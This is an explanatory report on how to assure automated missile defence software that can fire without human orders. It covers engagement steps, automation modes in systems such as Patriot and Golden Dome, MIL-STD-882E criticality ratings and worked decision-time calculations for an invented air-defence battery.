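# Assuring automated missile defence: how to judge AI systems that can fire on their own

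## What an automated missile defence system does and where software can fire it

Missile defence detects, tracks and intercepts missiles and rockets in flight. It overlaps with air defence, which also deals with aircraft and drones, and the same equipment often does both jobs. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air defence systems, divides such a system into four parts: radars, a command module that processes the radar data and plots possible points of interception, launchers, and the interceptors themselves, which may be missiles or gun rounds. The study cites an estimate that 89 states operate air defence systems.

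As aircraft and missiles became faster, crews had less time to react, and designers handed more of the work to computers. Many systems can now carry out an engagement (firing at an object, from the decision to the result) without a person ordering that shot. Whoever buys or approves such a system therefore needs assurance, meaning confidence, justified by evidence, that it will behave acceptably in stated conditions. The usual way to present the evidence is an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about the system to whatever supports it.

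Verification checks whether a system meets its written requirements. Validation checks whether a system that meets them does what its users need where they will use it. Suppose a requirement forbids firing at any aircraft that gives the correct friendly reply to a radio challenge. Engineers can verify in a laboratory that the software meets this requirement, but only validation would show that it could still shoot down a friendly aircraft whose radio is broken.

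### One engagement, step by step

When a cruise missile flies low towards an air base, the radar's pulses bounce off it. Software picks the echo out from noise, birds and hills, which is called detection. It then joins successive echoes into a track, a running estimate of one object's position and motion. A usable track takes time to form because a single echo gives little more than a position, and the software needs several to work out a reliable speed and heading.

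The next step is classification, which means deciding what kind of object the track is, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on a radar's transmissions). Software does this largely from the object's speed, height and path. Identification is a separate judgement about whether the object is friendly, hostile, civilian or unknown. A correct classification does not settle this, since both sides fly fighters. One aid is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Another is a map of approved engagement zones, which Bode and Watts say is built from the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft. Neither is conclusive, because a friendly aircraft's transponder can fail or its pilot can stray off the planned route. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) gives people the role of applying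 context from outside the system at this point. Hawley is a US Army engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot air defence system, on and off, for more than 35 years.

If several tracks look hostile, the command module ranks them using parameters that people programmed in advance, such as time to impact and the value of what each missile is heading for. Software then assigns a weapon by calculating which interception points each launcher's interceptors can reach in time. Finally, a person or a program gives the command to fire.

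The radar keeps tracking after the interceptor arrives. If the threat has broken up, the engagement is over. If the track continues, the system or its crew must assess whether there is time for another shot, and then fire again or stop. Patriot operators can also abort an interceptor already in flight.

The sequence can fail in two ways. A false engagement is firing at something that should not have been a target, such as an airliner or a friendly jet. A missed engagement is failing to fire at a real threat, or firing too late. Early mistakes affect the later steps. If software labels a friendly fighter as a missile, the system can rank it, choose a launcher and aim correctly based on that label, and still produce a false engagement.

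### Who acts in each mode

The same sequence can run with very different amounts of human involvement. The table gives the general pattern, though individual systems depart from it.

| Step | Manual mode | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and track | Software forms tracks; the operator checks and corrects them | Software forms tracks; the operator monitors | Software forms tracks; the operator monitors |
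| Classify and identify | The operator decides, using radar data, IFF and outside reports | Software proposes a label; the operator can change it | Software applies a label; the operator can challenge it if time allows |
| Rank threats and assign a weapon | The operator chooses the target and the launcher | Software recommends both; the operator accepts or changes them | Software chooses both |
| Fire | The operator orders the launch | Software waits for the operator's consent | Software fires unless the operator intervenes |
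| Assess, then fire again or stop | The operator judges the result and orders any second shot | Software reports the result; a second shot needs consent | Software can fire again unless the operator stops it |

Semi-automatic and automatic operation can look almost identical on the operator's screen until the moment of firing. Semi-automatic mode requires the operator to act before the system fires, so if a distracted or confused operator does nothing, the worst result is a missed engagement. If the operator does nothing in automatic mode, the system fires, whether the target is a missile or an airliner.

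Much of the literature describes these arrangements as a human "in the loop" (taking part in each decision) or "on the loop" (supervising), but the labels are not used consistently. Hawley calls Patriot's semi-automatic mode an in-the-loop arrangement. Bode and Watts, adapting a five-level scale, classify a program that selects targets and needs human approval as "on the loop", yet when they describe the firing stage, they treat approving weapons release as what puts a human "in the loop". An assessor who reads either phrase in a supplier's document therefore still has to ask whether the system will fire or hold fire if the operator does nothing.

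Bode and Watts argue that when a system runs at machine speed, even a formal requirement for approval can in practice give operators only a brief chance to object.

### Where existing systems sit

Phalanx, an American rapid-fire gun that warships carry as a last line of defence, is near the automatic end of the range. Guns and short-range missiles of this class engage threats within about 15 km. Bode and Watts cite British doctrine under which Phalanx in automatic mode can destroy incoming rockets within "very limited parameters". They also quote Lord Astor of Hever, who said in a 2014 answer to a parliamentary question to the Ministry of Defence that a human must authorise weapons release even with Phalanx. Both statements can be true if authorisation means switching on the automatic mode. In the quoted answer, Lord Astor does not specify when the human must give authorisation. The timing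 matters because a person who authorised fire an hour ago has a very different kind of control from one who authorises each burst.

Vehicle protection systems do a similar job for tanks, with even less time to respond. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 200 metres away arrives in roughly a second. The crew can't practically approve each shot in that time, so they instead decide whether to turn the system on.

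Patriot, which the US Army uses against both aircraft and ballistic missiles, has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed units not to use the automatic mode. Crews switched to automatic against Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War because, in Hawley's account, ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too short for a person to take part directly. Apparent success then led to what he calls "unwarranted trust" in the automatic mode. In 2003 Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Hawley's main criticism of the design is that automatic mode is mostly all-or-none, with few points at which an operator can influence the engagement logic while it runs.

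Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system, also covers both aircraft and ballistic missiles, and it too spans the scale. The crew can keep the firing decision or let the system fire within limits the crew has set beforehand. Iron Dome is Israel's defence against short-range rockets. In a 2012 report quoted by Bode and Watts, Human Rights Watch wrote that the operators of such systems accept or override the computer's plan within seconds. That description alone does not place Iron Dome on the scale, because a system that waits for its plan to be accepted is semi-automatic, while one that fires unless overridden is automatic.

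People who worry about autonomous weapons disagree over how much this matters. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on such weapons, has judged that Phalanx and Iron Dome seem to stay within meaningful human control because they work within tight parameters, target munitions rather than people, and let a person override them. Bode and Watts reply that an override is worth little unless the operator understands both the situation and how the software picks its targets, and they find that operators often lack one or the other. Their objection looks right as far as assurance goes, because showing that a system has an override doesn't show that people can use it well.

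### Written rules and learned components

Most of the automation described so far is old and follows rules that people wrote. An engineer decides, for instance, that a track above a certain speed and descending at a certain angle counts as a ballistic missile, and the software applies that test every time. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that Patriot's automatic logic came from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles from the early 1970s. Once Safeguard had permission to engage, the computer ran more or less the whole battle. That was tolerable for a nuclear war at the edge of space, but Patriot works lower down, in air full of other traffic, where mistakes in classification and identification are much more likely. Hawley calls Patriot's rules "brittle" there, meaning they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

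A learned component gets its behaviour from data. Engineers might take many radar recordings labelled with the correct answers and have a program adjust its internal numbers until its outputs match. Nobody writes a rule for telling a cruise missile from a light aircraft. That can help where the differences are too subtle to spell out, but it leaves assessors no rule to read and compare with the requirement.

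The term "AI" can cover both rule-based software and neural networks. Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then director of the US Missile Defense Agency, said in 2019 that many American weapon systems from 15 to 20 years earlier already contained a kind of AI. An official who promises AI in missile defence may mean a neural network or a faster version of the old rules, and the two need quite different assurance work.

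### Golden Dome and the claims about AI

The largest current programme in which this matters is Golden Dome, the missile shield the United States is building to protect its own territory. President Trump ordered it in January 2025. Its director, General Michael Guetlein, calls it a "system of systems" in written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America* (2026). It is meant to connect sensors on the ground and in space with many types of interceptor, eventually including some in orbit, through a shared command-and-control network. Some of the parts already exist. Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025), based on Pentagon briefing slides, lists Patriot among them.

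At a December 2025 forum, Guetlein compared Golden Dome with Iron Dome. He noted that Israel's three layers of defence cover an area about the size of New Jersey, while Golden Dome must cover the whole United States against more advanced threats (Reagan Foundation, *Defending the Homeland*, 2025, unofficial transcript). He puts the cost at about $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for the system outlined in the original presidential order, but Guetlein says his office is not building that system (Defense Daily, *Defense Watch*). The first stage is due in 2028. It would guard against an attack by a "rogue nation" or one meant to knock out the country's leadership, and the full version would follow by 2035 (Defense Daily, *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome*).

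The program had a first operational site by September 2026 and had twice tested its command and control, according to MeriTalk's *First Golden Dome Site Is Operational*. But Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the task force preparing for it was still holding planning sessions to work out a concept of operations, or how people will operate the whole system.

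Major General Frank Lozano, who ran the Army's missile programmes, gave the most concrete official account of AI's role early on, in March 2025. He told Defense News that the Army wanted AI in fire control (the calculations and commands that direct a weapon onto a target), partly to reduce the number of soldiers needed. The Army would list what operators do at each terminal, define the data behind each action, write a "decision rubric" that links the data to a decision, and then code algorithms to apply it. At certain trigger points the software would have no authority to continue and would have to return the decision to a person. The plan mixes the two kinds of automation. A rubric is a set of written rules, and Lozano did not specify whether the algorithms that apply it would be learned.

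Later statements have been broader. The slides that Defense One obtained in August 2025 included an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept", but officials did not explain what it would mean in practice. Edwards's *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome* (2026) reported that Guetlein called the shield "layered, integrated, and automated" in April 2026. His Senate testimony a few days later does not mention AI. By September, Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026) was reporting that senior military leaders saw a key role for AI in command and control. That month Guetlein said that the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and can move towards more automation as the threat accelerates. It is unsettled who may make that change. The quotation comes second-hand from an opinion article, Gopalaswamy and Dant's *Sensor-to-shooter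 is a decision, not a wire* (2026).

People outside the programme have gone further than its director:

- Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, argued that the timelines require fully autonomous command and control, with no human input, according to Sherman (2025), in *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*. Guetlein's peacetime description contradicts that as a general rule, though perhaps not for the heaviest attacks.
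- Dan Wald of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, speaking at the 2025 Space and Missile Defense Symposium, talked of moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop", and of cutting a team of a dozen to two, according to Defense One. But he also described software that gives recommendations for intercept, which could still be semi-automatic operation with a smaller crew.
- Gopalaswamy and Dant, who write from an industry viewpoint and want integration contractors to get the work, claim that the government "has not yet bought the decision", meaning the rules and software that connect sensors to weapons. Guetlein had said in December 2025 that companies were already working on command-and-control and fire-control software. The claim is too strong as it stands, unless they mean only the rules about which threats to engage and when.

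Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, is less measured than Guetlein. He wants an automated network that can detect threats and respond in milliseconds, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*. The article does not make clear whether "respond" includes firing. If it does, no person would have time to consent to the shot, but if it means passing a warning or a track to another unit, a person could still consent before anything is fired.

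There is little public information about learned components in service today. Defense One reports that some functions, such as target warning, already have "AI elements", but does not describe them. Kathy Warden, chief executive of the defence company Northrop Grumman, told the December forum that weapon systems already contain AI, and gave the example of aircraft that fly themselves. She added that fire control needs to be looked at differently and under governance. Neither Defense One nor Warden says that a learned component decides when a fielded missile defence system fires. AI-enabled fire control is planned for Golden Dome, but it is not publicly known whether it will include learned components, or at which steps, because Guetlein's office withholds the architecture to avoid giving adversaries a "heads up". Congressional Budget Office analysts received a briefing in September 2026 but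 could not reveal the details to the senators who questioned them in open session.

### An example battery

Real figures for reaction times and error rates are often secret too, so the worked arithmetic uses an invented air-defence battery, with one radar and several launchers, guarding an air base. The battery can run in semi-automatic or automatic mode. None of its numbers describes a real system.

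- Its radar detects low-flying missiles at 30 km. Radar cannot see far past the horizon, so a missile close to the ground stays hidden until it is fairly near.
- It needs 15 seconds from detection to form and classify a track.
- Its interceptors average 750 metres per second.
- It must intercept a missile no closer than 5 km from the base.
- It sees 4,000 friendly tracks for every hostile one, because the aircraft it protects take off and land beside it every day.

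## Deciding how much control the software has: advice or firing

The example battery's software will sometimes mislabel a track, and the harm depends on what the label can trigger. If an operator treats the label as one source among several, a wrong label may cause a few seconds of confusion. In automatic mode, it can lead the battery to shoot down an aircraft. Assurance therefore starts by classifying each software function by the harm it can cause and what could still prevent that harm.

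American weapons programmes decide how much control software has using *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), the US Department of Defense's standard practice for system safety. The standard rates most hazards by severity and probability. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from records of many valves, but most software is written for one application, so past records are a poor guide to how often it will fail. For software, the standard therefore replaces probability with the degree of control the software has over the hardware. *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) describes this substitution as unique to the standard.

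Slides published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, quote the *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* on fault trees, which are diagrams of how separate failures combine into an accident. If no analysis supports a piece of software, the analyst is supposed to assume that an error is certain and set its probability to one.

### The five control categories

In the standard, "mishap" means an accident, and "control entity" is best read as a person or separate device that can intervene.

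| Category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls potentially dangerous hardware "without the possibility of predetermined safe detection and intervention by a control entity" |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to detect a problem and step in. The category also covers a display that calls for an immediate, predetermined action by an operator, where a fault or delay would let the mishap happen |
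| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands "requiring a control entity to complete the command function", with redundant, independent protection against each defined hazard. The category also covers safety-critical information used for critical decisions, if several such protections exist |
| 4. Influential | Produces safety-related information that an operator uses in decisions, "but does not require operator action to avoid a mishap" |
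| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over such hardware and supplies no safety-significant or time-sensitive information |

A "semi-autonomous" weapon fires unless something stops it in time. Despite the similar name, this describes the battery's automatic mode at its best, not its semi-automatic mode. Semi-automatic mode, in which the software waits for consent, fits category 3, but only if the independent protections exist.

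### From category to required work

The other input is severity. A mishap is catastrophic if it could kill someone, cause permanent total disability or irreversible and significant environmental damage, or cost $10 million or more. Shooting down a crewed aircraft falls into this category. A mishap is critical if it could leave someone with a permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, or cost between $1 million and $10 million. The marginal and negligible categories cover lesser injuries and losses.

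Analysts must judge severity before they count any safeguards, according to the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' guide *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018). They consider four ways each function could fail and rate its severity by the worst consequence. For example, a fire command might never go out, or it might go out corrupted, before the launcher is ready, or too late.

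Category and severity together give a software criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 demands the most work.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

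The index determines the level of rigour, meaning the minimum set of analysis and test tasks. Index 5 requires no safety-specific work once safety engineers have confirmed the rating. Index 4 requires safety-specific testing. Index 3 requires in-depth safety-specific testing, plus analysis of the requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds analysis of the design, and index 1 adds analysis of the code.

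A programme can skip index 1 tasks or leave them incomplete, but it must then record the software's contribution to system risk as high. The programme manager has to document a choice between paying for the work and preparing a formal request for someone to accept a high risk. Smith (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference talk named after the standard, adds that when the programme does finish the tasks, the analyst uses the results to reassess the original hazard. The index therefore sets only how thoroughly to examine the software and does not measure risk.

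Where the harm is catastrophic, the matrix gives categories 1 and 2 the same index, so a contractor must do the same minimum work whether or not the crew can stop the weapon in time. The argument for having a usable override must therefore come from elsewhere in the assurance case. Adding a consent step, which moves the software from category 2 to category 3, removes only the code analysis from the minimum list.

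Whatever the index, the tasks only raise confidence that the software performs as its requirements specify, so a mistake in the requirements can remain after every task is done.

### One classifier in three roles

Suppose the battery's track classifier has labelled an object as a missile. The table rates three uses of that label. In each case, the harm considered is the death of a friendly aircrew.

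| What the label does | Category | Index | Minimum work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours the track on a display, while the operator identifies it from other sources | 4 | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
| Recommends a shot that a person must approve, with independent protection against a wrong label | 3 | 2 | The same, plus analysis of the design |
| Fires unless a person stops it | 2 if the person has time to step in, otherwise 1 | 1 | The same, plus analysis of the code |

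The display's low rating could easily change without any change to the software. Category 4 covers "safety-related" information, and the definitions that Smith reproduces reserve that term for marginal or negligible harm. Read strictly, the category excludes a colour that might contribute to a death, even though the matrix has a cell for that combination. An assessor could reasonably put the display in category 3, at index 2. If the crew has standing orders to engage whatever turns red, the display requires an immediate, predetermined action, which puts it in category 2, at index 1.

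The display is harder to rate when it fails to turn an incoming missile red. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) defines a mishap as an unintentional event. An enemy strike is intentional, so on this reading a missed engagement is poor performance and falls outside the safety analysis. If the programme counts the strike as a mishap, however, somebody must act to avoid it, so category 4 no longer fits and the display rises to index 1. The second reading suits a defensive weapon better, since people at the base rely on the display for their lives. A programme should record which reading it adopts, because two teams could otherwise rate the same display two levels apart and both cite the standard.

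The recommendation's rating depends on whether the protection is independent. If the operator sees only the classifier's label, their approval adds no separate check on whether the label is right. The function then doesn't meet the definition of category 3 and moves to index 1.

A rating also lapses when the software's use changes. The standard calls for assigning control categories again when older software joins a system of systems such as Golden Dome. A label that was once only displayed on a Patriot screen could be sent over a shared network and start an engagement elsewhere.

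### The standard has no AI revision yet

MIL-STD-882E appears not to have been revised to cover AI by October 2026. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists a September 2023 amendment as the current version. *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), a Pentagon presentation on the standard's future, links that amendment to policy on civilian harm.

A successor to 882E has been in preparation for years. Green, giving his own views, reported that Air Force Materiel Command drafted a revision F in January 2021. Its cover letter called the existing guidance "woefully lacking" on machine learning, but the draft's criticality matrix for AI was unfinished. A working group chartered later that year found 62 gaps in the standard. DeLuca and Vega said the group might recommend revising it, cancelling it in favour of a non-government standard, or combining the two. *System Safety Engineering*,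 a web page of the Pentagon's research and engineering office, OUSD(R&E), still lists the update as the group's task. A May 2026 safety supplement from the Department of the Air Force, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP*, still cites 882E.

The method's control categories carry over to AI fairly well, since they describe what an output can do, regardless of how engineers produced it. The tasks are poorly suited to AI because a neural network has no written rules for code analysis to inspect. Green summarises one proposed remedy, fourteen extra tasks by the Navy engineer Bruce Nagy.

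Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, described how the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command was rewriting its own rules without waiting for revision F, including the criteria for how much control software has. The office's scale for AI runs from assistance, through teaming with a person, to decisions that a person can override and finally decisions that nobody can override. For aviation systems, Mutuel expected requests for approval at every level except the last. A missile defence could reach that last level unintentionally if it has an override but the engagement ends before a person can use it.

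### What a system that fires must prove

An advisory tool is software that has no physical effect until a person acts on its output. A triggering system starts a physical response unless something stops it. Both must produce accurate outputs, but assessing a triggering system also requires evidence about the path from its output to the launcher.

The evidence must first establish the longest time the software can take to respond, not just the average. Suppose the battery normally sends a fire command 0.2 seconds after it classifies a track, but takes 3 seconds when the number of tracks peaks. At 750 metres per second, the delay leaves an interceptor about 2.1 km behind where it would have been. An average taken over months of quiet traffic would hide this delay, and the peak is likely to come during an attack. In a planning tool, a 3-second delay would mostly be an inconvenience to the user.

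Arming and interlocks are the barriers to firing. Arming is a deliberate step that makes a launch possible. An interlock blocks the launch until a separate condition holds, for instance that the maintenance crew has left the launcher and that the launcher isn't pointing at the base's own buildings. Testers should leave one condition unmet at a time and check that the launcher does not fire. They should also look for any single fault that could satisfy two conditions at once. If the classifier's computer also sets the signal that reports the launcher as armed, one crash could defeat both barriers.

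The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities recommend listing what the system should never do, then confirming that it either can't do those things or has interlocks to prevent them. They give "Issue Fire Command" as an example of a requirement that adds to the danger. Engineers have to write more detailed requirements to limit that danger, and trace each one to the hazard it reduces.

An operator can ignore an advisory tool's plan, but needs a working abort to stop a system that fires on its own. The assessor needs evidence of how late the abort still works and how long it takes over a poor radio link. If the abort works after launch, as Patriot's does, the assessor also needs to know where the debris would fall.

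Failed inputs are more dangerous because they can look like valid ones. If the battery's IFF interrogator breaks, no aircraft returns a friendly reply, and badly designed software could treat every aircraft in range as suspicious. The software has to distinguish an aircraft that did not reply from one it could not query. A frozen radar feed causes similar trouble because the last known track can still look normal on the screen. A clear warning that the data are stale may be enough in an advisory tool, but a triggering system also needs a rule for whether to keep firing when its data are no longer reliable.

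Finally, the command must reach only the intended launcher. An order for one launcher must not set off its neighbour, a repeated network message must not cause a second shot, and an exercise must not send simulated orders to live weapons. Testers have to check this across the whole chain, including with deliberately corrupted, delayed and duplicated messages. Bench tests of the software aren't enough, because the fault may lie in the cabling, the addressing or another contractor's equipment.

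### What an advisory tool needs instead

An advisory tool works through someone's judgement, so its assurance has to cover its effect on that judgement. Part of this is calibrated confidence, meaning that the tool's stated probabilities match how often it is right. If the classifier marks 200 test tracks as "90% likely to be a missile", about 180 of them should be missiles. If only 120 are, the label is still usually correct, but the stated probability is too high and gives operators false confidence. Calibration also depends on the mix of traffic. A tool tuned on recordings in which half the tracks were missiles will overstate the threat at an air base where almost everything in the sky is friendly.

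Programmes also need evidence of how people use the tool. Green's list of failure modes for AI systems includes operators trusting the output too much and operators ignoring it. Accuracy tests on the software alone can't detect either. A useful trial runs real crews through the same scenarios with and without the tool, and includes cases in which the tool is wrong. It measures how often the crews catch the errors and how often they reject good advice. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, give good reason to expect that crews will catch fewer errors than designers hope.

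A system that recommends shots and fires once a person approves needs both kinds of evidence, because its recommendation influences that person's decision and the approval triggers the launch.

### Why there is no safe default

Much of industrial safety relies on a safe state, a condition the machine can fall back to when something goes wrong. If a person steps through the light beam around a factory robot, the robot stops. If it stops without good reason, the factory loses only some production, so designers can make it very quick to stop.

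Emergency-shutdown systems in chemical plants look closer to missile defence, because they too must act within seconds, often without human approval. When pressure in a vessel climbs too high, the system closes valves and cuts the feed. Unlike firing an interceptor, shutting down is usually the safe choice. Shutdowns carry some risk, especially in processes that need continuous cooling, but an unnecessary one mostly costs money. So engineers can install two pressure sensors and let either one trigger the shutdown, accepting more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed emergencies.

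In the example battery, the same arrangement would let either of two sensors authorise a shot. The battery would stop more missiles but also fire at more friendly aircraft. Requiring both sensors to agree would mean fewer shots at friendly aircraft but more missed missiles. Neither option is the cautious one, because firing can kill a friendly crew and holding fire can let a missile reach the base.

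Green passes on standard engineering advice from Bonnie Johnson of the Naval Postgraduate School that a system should remain safe when it fails, for example by alerting the operator and allowing manual operation. This is sound when the operator has a minute to take over. But with only a few seconds left, handing the decision to someone who hasn't been following the track amounts to holding fire.

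Restarting causes the same difficulty. One example of a high-level safety requirement from the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities is that a system must start up in a known safe state. For a launcher, that means disarmed when there is no attack, but if the computer reboots during an attack, a disarmed launcher may be the most dangerous outcome.

The programme has to decide in advance, and on the record, whether the battery will hold fire or keep firing when an input fails in each situation. After an IFF failure, for example, it might hold fire in peacetime, when airliners are about, but keep firing at tracks on a ballistic path during a declared attack. Guetlein's plan to vary Golden Dome's automation with the threat allows for such a scheme. The criticality matrix doesn't help with the choice, because wrongful shots and missed missiles can both be catastrophic and so lead to the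 same index, even though they call for opposite defaults. Assessors should therefore ask, for every input that could fail, which default applies and who chose it.

### When advice amounts to a decision

Suppliers have an incentive to call software advisory because the label suggests a lower index, less work and an easier approval. It also lets officials keep a promise that a human decides. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report from June 2026, describes revised US targeting doctrine that foresees systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor. A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop" for critical operational decisions. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics told a Washington hearing in September that such targeting might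 move too fast for humans to check. Both reports concern choosing targets to attack, which usually allows more time than an incoming missile does, so any doubt about human checking is greater in missile defence.

Software that recommends firing is only advisory if the operator is able to recognise and refuse a wrong recommendation. Suppose the software recommends firing at a track it has classified as a cruise missile, but the track is a friendly jet with a dead transponder. To refuse, the operator needs evidence for a different view and enough time to form one. The speed, height and IFF result on the screen may not provide that evidence, because they can all be wrong together if the same software attached them to the same faulty track. A call from the control tower about a damaged aircraft coming home would be independent. An operator who lacks that kind of information, or the time to use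 it, can only accept the recommendation or guess, so the software has in effect made the decision.

MIL-STD-882E already partly supports this view, because it places a display that demands an immediate, predetermined action in the same category as software that controls the hardware directly. However, taken literally, the accompanying note on timing means that the time available is no longer than an adequate response requires, which would leave the operator with just enough time or too little. The drafters presumably meant the reverse. Under either reading, an assessor should ask for response times measured with real crews rather than rely on the note.

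The standard ranks ways of reducing a hazard, with redesign at the top and procedures and training at the bottom, and it warns against relying on the bottom rank alone where the harm could be critical or catastrophic. Training operators to question the software, which a supplier may propose, belongs to that bottom rank. It is weak even for a training measure, because operators would have only seconds to overrule the classifier and only the classifier's own data to judge by.

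Requiring an operator's consent for each shot prevents some accidents even if the operator approves every recommendation. The system cannot fire while nobody is at the console, so a software fault at three in the morning or during maintenance produces an unanswered prompt and no launch. Consent also limits how fast errors can accumulate, because an operator can't approve forty shots in a second and may well stop after the first one goes visibly wrong. The operator doesn't need to understand the classifier for consent to have these benefits, but does need to actively approve each shot. A system that treats five seconds of silence as approval, or lets the crew lock the approval button down, is operating in automatic mode.

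Both arguments hold, but for different hazards, and the standard's method can accommodate them. In Smith's procedure, the analyst identifies a hazard and then judges how much control the software has over it. If the hazard is that the battery fires while unattended, the consent step is an independent barrier, and category 3 is fair. If the hazard is that the battery fires at a mislabelled friendly jet, an operator who lacks either time or independent information is no barrier, and the recommendation belongs in category 1 or 2. The function has to meet the stricter of its ratings, which here is index 1, the same as if the battery fired by itself.

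## Working out how much time a person has to decide

An operator can only refuse a bad recommendation if there is time to do so. Engineers can calculate the upper limit of that time from speeds and distances before anyone builds the system. The result is the decision window, which opens when the software has classified a track and closes at the last useful moment to fire:

Decision window = time until the threat reaches the closest permitted intercept point − interceptor flight time to that point − time to form and classify the track

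The clock starts when the radar first detects the threat.

### The window for the example battery

Suppose a cruise missile flies towards the example battery at 250 metres per second, about as fast as an airliner.

1. The radar detects the missile at 30 km, and the battery must intercept it no closer than 5 km from the base. The missile covers the 25 km between those points in 25,000 ÷ 250 = 100 seconds.
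2. An interceptor takes 5,000 ÷ 750 = 6.7 seconds to reach the 5 km point, so it must leave the launcher by second 93.3.
3. The software spends the first 15 seconds forming and classifying the track, which leaves 93.3 − 15 = 78.3 seconds.

The operator has about 78 seconds, assuming the launchers stand at the base, the missile flies straight in at a constant speed and the fire command arrives instantly. That time must cover noticing the alert, reading the track, calling anyone who might know more and giving consent.

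An operator who uses all 78 seconds gets only one shot. To allow a second, the second interceptor must leave by second 93.3. Assessing the first shot takes 10 seconds, so the first interception must happen by second 83.3. The missile is then about 9.2 km from the base, and an interceptor takes 12.2 seconds to reach it, so the first interceptor must leave by second 71.1. Subtracting the 15 seconds of tracking leaves the operator about 56 seconds to decide.

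If eight such missiles arrive together, one operator who handles them in turn has 56 ÷ 8 = 7 seconds for each. That is optimistic, because in semi-automatic mode the operator must also approve any second shot. If the operator approves the first shot after 7 seconds, its result comes in roughly 35 seconds later, while the operator is still deciding about the sixth missile.

A missile travelling at 900 metres per second covers the same 25 km in 27.8 seconds. Subtracting 6.7 seconds of interceptor flight and 15 seconds of tracking leaves the operator about 6 seconds to decide. A second shot is impossible, since the first interception would have to happen by second 11.1, before the software has finished classifying the track. Small delays also take up a larger share of the decision time. If heavy traffic slows the software by 2.8 seconds, as in the earlier example, the operator loses nearly half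 of it. At about 1,150 metres per second, the operator has no time to decide.

These figures apply to semi-automatic mode. In automatic mode, the battery can fire as soon as it classifies the track, so the operator cannot object before launch unless the designers build in a delay. After launch, the operator can abort only while the interceptor is in flight. An interceptor launched at second 15 flies for about 26 seconds before it meets the slower missile and about 10 seconds before it meets the faster one. An assessor deciding between control categories 1 and 2 needs these flight times, minus the time an abort takes.

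### Decision times in real systems

Short-range ballistic missiles leave a person some time to decide. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student case study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives flight times of 3 to 4 minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud missile and 6 to 7 minutes for its Al Hussein. It allows 20 seconds to detect a launch, 10 to 60 seconds for the Patriot crew to verify and identify the track, and 20 seconds to select a launcher and load data into the interceptor. These steps can take up to 100 seconds, more than half of a 3-minute flight, before the interceptor launches. The figures are rough and assume that a sensor detects the missile soon after launch.

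Vehicle protection systems leave a person no time to decide. Two of them, Trophy and Iron Fist, defeat incoming rockets in milliseconds, according to *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation.

An intercontinental missile takes about 40 minutes to fly from North Korea to Boston. One way to stop it is to hit it in its boost phase, while its engines are still burning and before it has released any warheads, but that phase lasts only a few minutes. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) points out that the order that created Golden Dome calls for space-based interceptors that can hit missiles in this phase.

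The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) works out the timing for two North Korean missiles. Sensors would first detect the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 about 45 seconds after launch. The defence would need another 20 seconds to calculate where to aim, so it could fire at 65 seconds. The solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 burns out sooner but is easier to detect early, and the defence could fire at it 45 seconds after launch.

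The study defines "decision time" as any extra time after the defence has first estimated the missile's path. People could use it to check whether the launch is really an intercontinental missile, rather than another missile or a decoy, and whether their own system is working properly. In the study's main calculations, the decision time is zero. To protect the whole continental United States, an interceptor must reach the Hwasong-15 by about 260 seconds after launch and the Hwasong-18 by 145 seconds. The interceptor needs nearly all the remaining time to get there.

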